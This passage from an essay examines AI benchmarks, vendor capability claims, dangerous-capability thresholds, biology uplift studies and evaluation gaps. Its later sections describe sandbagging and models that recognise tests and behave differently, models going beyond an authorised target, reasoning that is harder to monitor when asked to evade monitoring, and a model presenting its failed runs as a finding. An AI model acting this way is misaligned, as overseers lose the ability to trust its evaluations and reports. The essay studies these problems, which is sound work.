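Epoch AI's board game is a harder case. Astra's leap came partly from a card that let it skip much of the planning the test was supposed to measure. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI agrees that this was legitimate. It banned the card anyway. The timing looks suspicious, but there are good reasons to consider this a fair correction:

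- Epoch AI explained which skills the card bypassed.
- The ban applies to every new model.
- Astra's published score comes from a run without the card, so the model still gets credit for beating the median person.
- Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as well.

The comparison with people is now less fair because they played in July and August, when the card was legal. The reference line for the best human therefore reflects a tactic that models can no longer use.

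A correction is most suspect when it applies only to AI or lacks evidence. The University of Sydney article dismisses rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam as models getting better at its kinds of questions. That could be true, and researchers could check it by testing models on new expert questions in other formats. Without such a check, a critic could say the same about any test score.

It helps to define success before the results come in. Humanity's Last Exam said early on that high accuracy would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". It stated this limit before a model reached 65%, so the limit was not a reaction to that score. Epoch AI also set a threshold before Astra appeared, when it offered its human players a bonus for "expert performance", defined as meeting at least 15 of the 21 objectives.

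### A routine for review

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers decide when to revise or retire a benchmark while they are still designing it. A workable routine might be:

1. Before release, state the limit the test measures, the score that would count as passing, and what a pass won't show.
2. Attach a date, the model names and the settings to every finding of failure.
3. Review the test when the top five models are within the noise, when one score jumps far more than the model's other results would suggest, or when an audit finds faults. Otherwise, review it every six months.
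4. At each review, read a sample of the attempts to see why systems passed or failed.
5. Give every change a version number and an entry in a public log.
6. Run several older models on the new version.
7. Keep retired items, and report results with and without them.

Reading the attempts is slow, but AI can do part of it. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. A study like this gives whoever makes the next test a list of specific weaknesses to look for.

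Benchmarks can change quickly. The board game benchmark reached its fourth version in under three months, and Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its chess puzzles to fix problems, some of which an outside audit had found. Testing old models on the new version makes it possible to compare scores across versions. Suppose three old models scored 40%, 50% and 60% on the first version, then 47%, 57% and 67% on the second. A new model that scores 75% on the second version looks 15 points better than the old record of 60%, but seven of those points come from the change of test.

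Developers withdraw old models, so evaluators should do these reruns as soon as they change the test. They should also save the old models' answers so that they can regrade them if only the marking changes. For the card ban, Epoch AI replaced the scores of three recent models but kept the older models' scores, because its experiments suggested that the ban wouldn't affect those. This is a reasonable way to save money because Epoch AI discloses it on the page.

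Evaluators also need to take care when they retire tasks, because a score on the remaining tasks alone can greatly understate how much of the work AI can do. If a test starts with 100 tasks and evaluators retire the 60 that models do reliably, a new model that solves 20 of the other 40 scores 50% on the current test but would score about 80% on the original.

A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for comparing others. In November 2026, the best models all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but the smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5% on it and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2. A firm choosing a cheap model could learn something from both tests.

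Benchmark tasks are usually text-only, take a person a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and are things that human experts do better than AI. Burnham, at Epoch AI, recommends relaxing one of these features in the next test. Evaluators could use photographs, projects that last weeks, work that only people can judge, or problems that nobody has solved. Burnham also suggests trying a few hard examples on current models before taking six months to build the full set, because the tasks may already be too easy. In Adamczewski's coding benchmark, MirrorCode, AI must rebuild existing programs without seeing their code, and models could already do many of the early tasks before Epoch AI had finished building it.

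## How should claims about capability be read?

Most people come across a test result in a launch announcement, a news story or a newsletter. The settings, the scaffold and the human baseline are in a footnote, if they appear at all. Five questions recover most of what matters:

1. Which system is it, with which scaffold and safeguards?
2. Which tasks did it do, and who chose them?
3. Under what conditions did it do them, including effort, time, number of attempts and human help?
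4. Whom or what does the claim compare it with?
5. What should happen outside the test if the claim is true?

The last question matters because a claim that predicts nothing can't turn out to be wrong. The answer should be a criterion claim, like the earlier one about how many lease summaries lawyers will accept.

It can be hard to tell which model produced a result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in black-hole physics among those the new models solved before release. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), the preprint for one such calculation names only an internal Claude research model, without a version. They may well be the same model, but a physicist who pays for Fable 5.2 can't be sure. Fable and Mythos also share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger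 safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so a score for one may not apply to the other in those fields.

### "Unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced a new frontier in computer and browser use, with the model handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Three of the benchmarks in the announcement come fairly close to office work:

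| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

Astra leads on all three, although OpenAI gives no score for Fable 5.1 on the first two. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. AutomationBench gives no credit for unfinished work, and Astra failed more than half of its tasks. Each score is the highest at any effort setting, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the versions it tested.

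The claim that Astra's accuracy is unmatched doesn't hold on every benchmark OpenAI reported. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). The main evidence for its speed is that it took about half as long per OSWorld task as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show that it is faster than every rival.

The evidence is weakest for judgement. An executive at the legal AI company Harvey said that Astra approaches legal work like a discerning lawyer. On OpenAI's internal test of whether a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, Astra had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. These are good signs, but a month later Astra presented its own failed runs to Epoch AI as a research finding.

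A version of the claim that the evidence supports would be:

At its best settings, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than OpenAI's previous model and the Claude models tested alongside it on three benchmarks of office work on a computer. On the strictest benchmark, it finishes about four in ten tasks, more than twice as many as its predecessor. On another, it takes about half the time.

This is still an impressive claim. If it is true, a firm that switches from Sol to Astra for work across several applications will get many more finished tasks but will still have to check all of them.

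Some early users made stronger claims than OpenAI did. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens and concluded that models like Astra are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Its testers had built a dozen tools for their own use and trained an AI to play a complicated board game. Real projects like these provide evidence that a benchmark can't, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. The newsletter's price of $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens, also covers only one agent. The testers often ran 20 to 50 at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at that rate.

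### Is Claude Fable 5.2 a "jagged AGI"?

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judges Fable 5.2 without relying on benchmarks. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. The definition excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only one part of them. By this definition, he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

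Mollick gave the model difficult projects with very short instructions. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan by the end of a semester. He stopped the trial before the business launched.

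Fable also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors but called the first version a "brutal slog". The next attempt was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also wrote confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

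Mollick is well qualified to judge a business plan, and these open-ended requests are much more like real work than benchmark items. But they are weak evidence for a claim about "most" tasks or experts, because one person chose the projects and nobody gave them to human experts for comparison. As with Opus's five successes on the tax deadline, even a perfect score on five random tasks would barely support "most tasks", and it would not test "most experts".

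Other evidence also fits the word "jagged". Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements on average but didn't complete any task to the standard for employees. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends it for long and difficult tasks but thinks it isn't appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

Mollick's trials support a claim like this:

With short instructions and a little feedback, Claude Fable 5.2 can produce software, research and business plans that an experienced professor considers as good as skilled human work. It may fail to detect when the result is dull or misses the point, and nobody has shown that it can run a business it has planned.

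This drops the comparison with most experts but keeps Mollick's most useful observation, that the remaining failures are mostly of taste and judgement. A user can prepare for those by planning to review a first draft.

### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

A buyer who believes an inflated claim wastes money. In safety decisions, overestimating or underestimating a model can do serious harm. A laboratory that underestimates its capability may release a model that helps people build weapons, and one that overestimates it may keep a useful tool from medical researchers.

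Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. They describe a level of ability in advance, test each new model for signs of it, and add safeguards such as filters or restricted access if the model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks describing this process.

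The tests often leave the developer unsure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold, although its tests had found no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5. Normally, a company should have to show that its model has an ability it advertises. For dangerous abilities the burden of proof is reversed, and the company should have to show that the model lacks them before releasing it without safeguards.

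OpenAI had stronger evidence when it decided that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that test. Expert-led assessments also found that, without its safeguards, Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected browsers. This claim does much better on the five questions than the one about professional work, because it specifies the version of the system, the task and an outcome that people observed.

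The same test shows why a low score is weak evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5% on the newer flaws, but OpenAI explains that a 300-turn limit held it back. In a run that hit fewer limits, it scored 11.5%. A real attacker wouldn't have to stop after 300 turns. Bengio and colleagues also mention reports that outsiders with better scaffolds found greater cyber abilities than developers had measured before release. Refusals can lower a score too, but a model that refuses a biology question may still answer it for someone who gets around the safeguard.

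In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect regulators to use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. They reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and concluded that safety tests need as much scrutiny as the models. One problem they cite is that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one.

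### A virology test and a laboratory trial

A high score, by contrast, may overstate what a person could do with the model's help. Biology provides the best evidence, because researchers have tested similar models both on written questions and in a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test taker must identify all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

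The specialists' average score of 22.2% understates their competence. Someone who judged each of a question's ten statements correctly 86% of the time would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time, if the errors were independent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish.

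Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested whether AI helps novices with such questions. Ten people without a science background worked through several written biology benchmarks, alternating between tasks with and without AI. On the virology test they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is above the specialists' average. Across all the benchmarks, AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate" according to the paper, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4.

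*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that stood in for steps in a procedure with both medical and harmful uses. They worked without guidance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

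| | Virology test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 153 |
| Measure of success | Questions answered correctly | People who completed three core tasks |
| Without AI | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 27.7% | 5.2% |
| Specialists | 22.2% | Not tested |

In the laboratory, four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age doesn't explain the contrast with the written test. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, as in the trial of medical advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

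But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks (68.8% against 55.3% on one of them) and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. To have an 80% chance, a new trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many.

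The trial also couldn't show what today's models would do, because it ended in August 2025 and several generations of models have come out since. Participants got four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. The trial didn't test people with laboratory training, or whether participants could obtain materials and combine the steps into one project. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues themselves warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

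The virology score is evidence that mid-2025 models could answer difficult written questions better than most specialists. The trial suggests that such models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Neither result is enough to say confidently how much a current model would help a determined person with some training.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as an artificial setting or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. A model that has learned to associate those features with grading may behave more carefully when they appear, or hide an ability. Researchers have observed deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, in experiments. A model only has to respond differently to different inputs to do this,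 so it need not be conscious or hostile to its developers.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%, while users whose requests it never takes for tests will experience a rate of 5%.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond an authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as other tests in the announcement also suggest, but a model that recognised the test could get the same result. Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's when a test asks it to evade monitoring.

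According to Bengio and colleagues, it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives this as a reason to trust some assessments less.

### Should anyone act on imperfect scores?

Bengio and colleagues say that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They give three causes: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour with real users, and testers can't anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

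This leaves governments with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose ineffective or harmful rules, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report doesn't recommend a policy.

The case for acting begins with the size of the possible harm. Let p be the chance that a model would give dangerous help, H the harm that would follow, s the share of it that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including lost benefits. Safeguards are worthwhile when:

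p × s × H > C

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion harm, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. No virology score or trial of 153 people can show that the chance is below 1%.

Timing strengthens the case, because newer models had already come out by the time Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published their results, six months after their trial ended. If a government insists on a completed trial of the current model, that model will be old when the results arrive. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

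People who would rather wait can point out that H is usually a guess, and that a large enough guess can justify almost any restriction. They can also cite the trial, in which novices got much less help than the benchmark suggested. Strict rules based on the benchmark could have slowed legitimate medical research for little gain. Restrictions on cyber abilities can hold back defenders, who need many of the same tools as attackers.

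Safeguards may also prevent less harm than their designers hope. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If an equally capable model is available to download, restricting one company's product may achieve very little.

These objections apply most strongly to measures that are expensive or hard to undo, and much less to temporary access limits, monitoring and better tests, which cost less and which developers can relax when new evidence arrives. Zhang, Knight and colleagues want developers and governments either to show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen safeguards substantially. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, whose trial found that models helped much less, want policy to keep changing in response to repeated tests with real people. Both positions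 are compatible with using the less expensive safeguards while there is doubt and requiring stronger evidence for permanent restrictions.

In 2026, Anthropic similarly began by limiting a Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it considered existing safeguards inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5, a version with new safeguards, to the public less than three months later. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason for it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has an established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.
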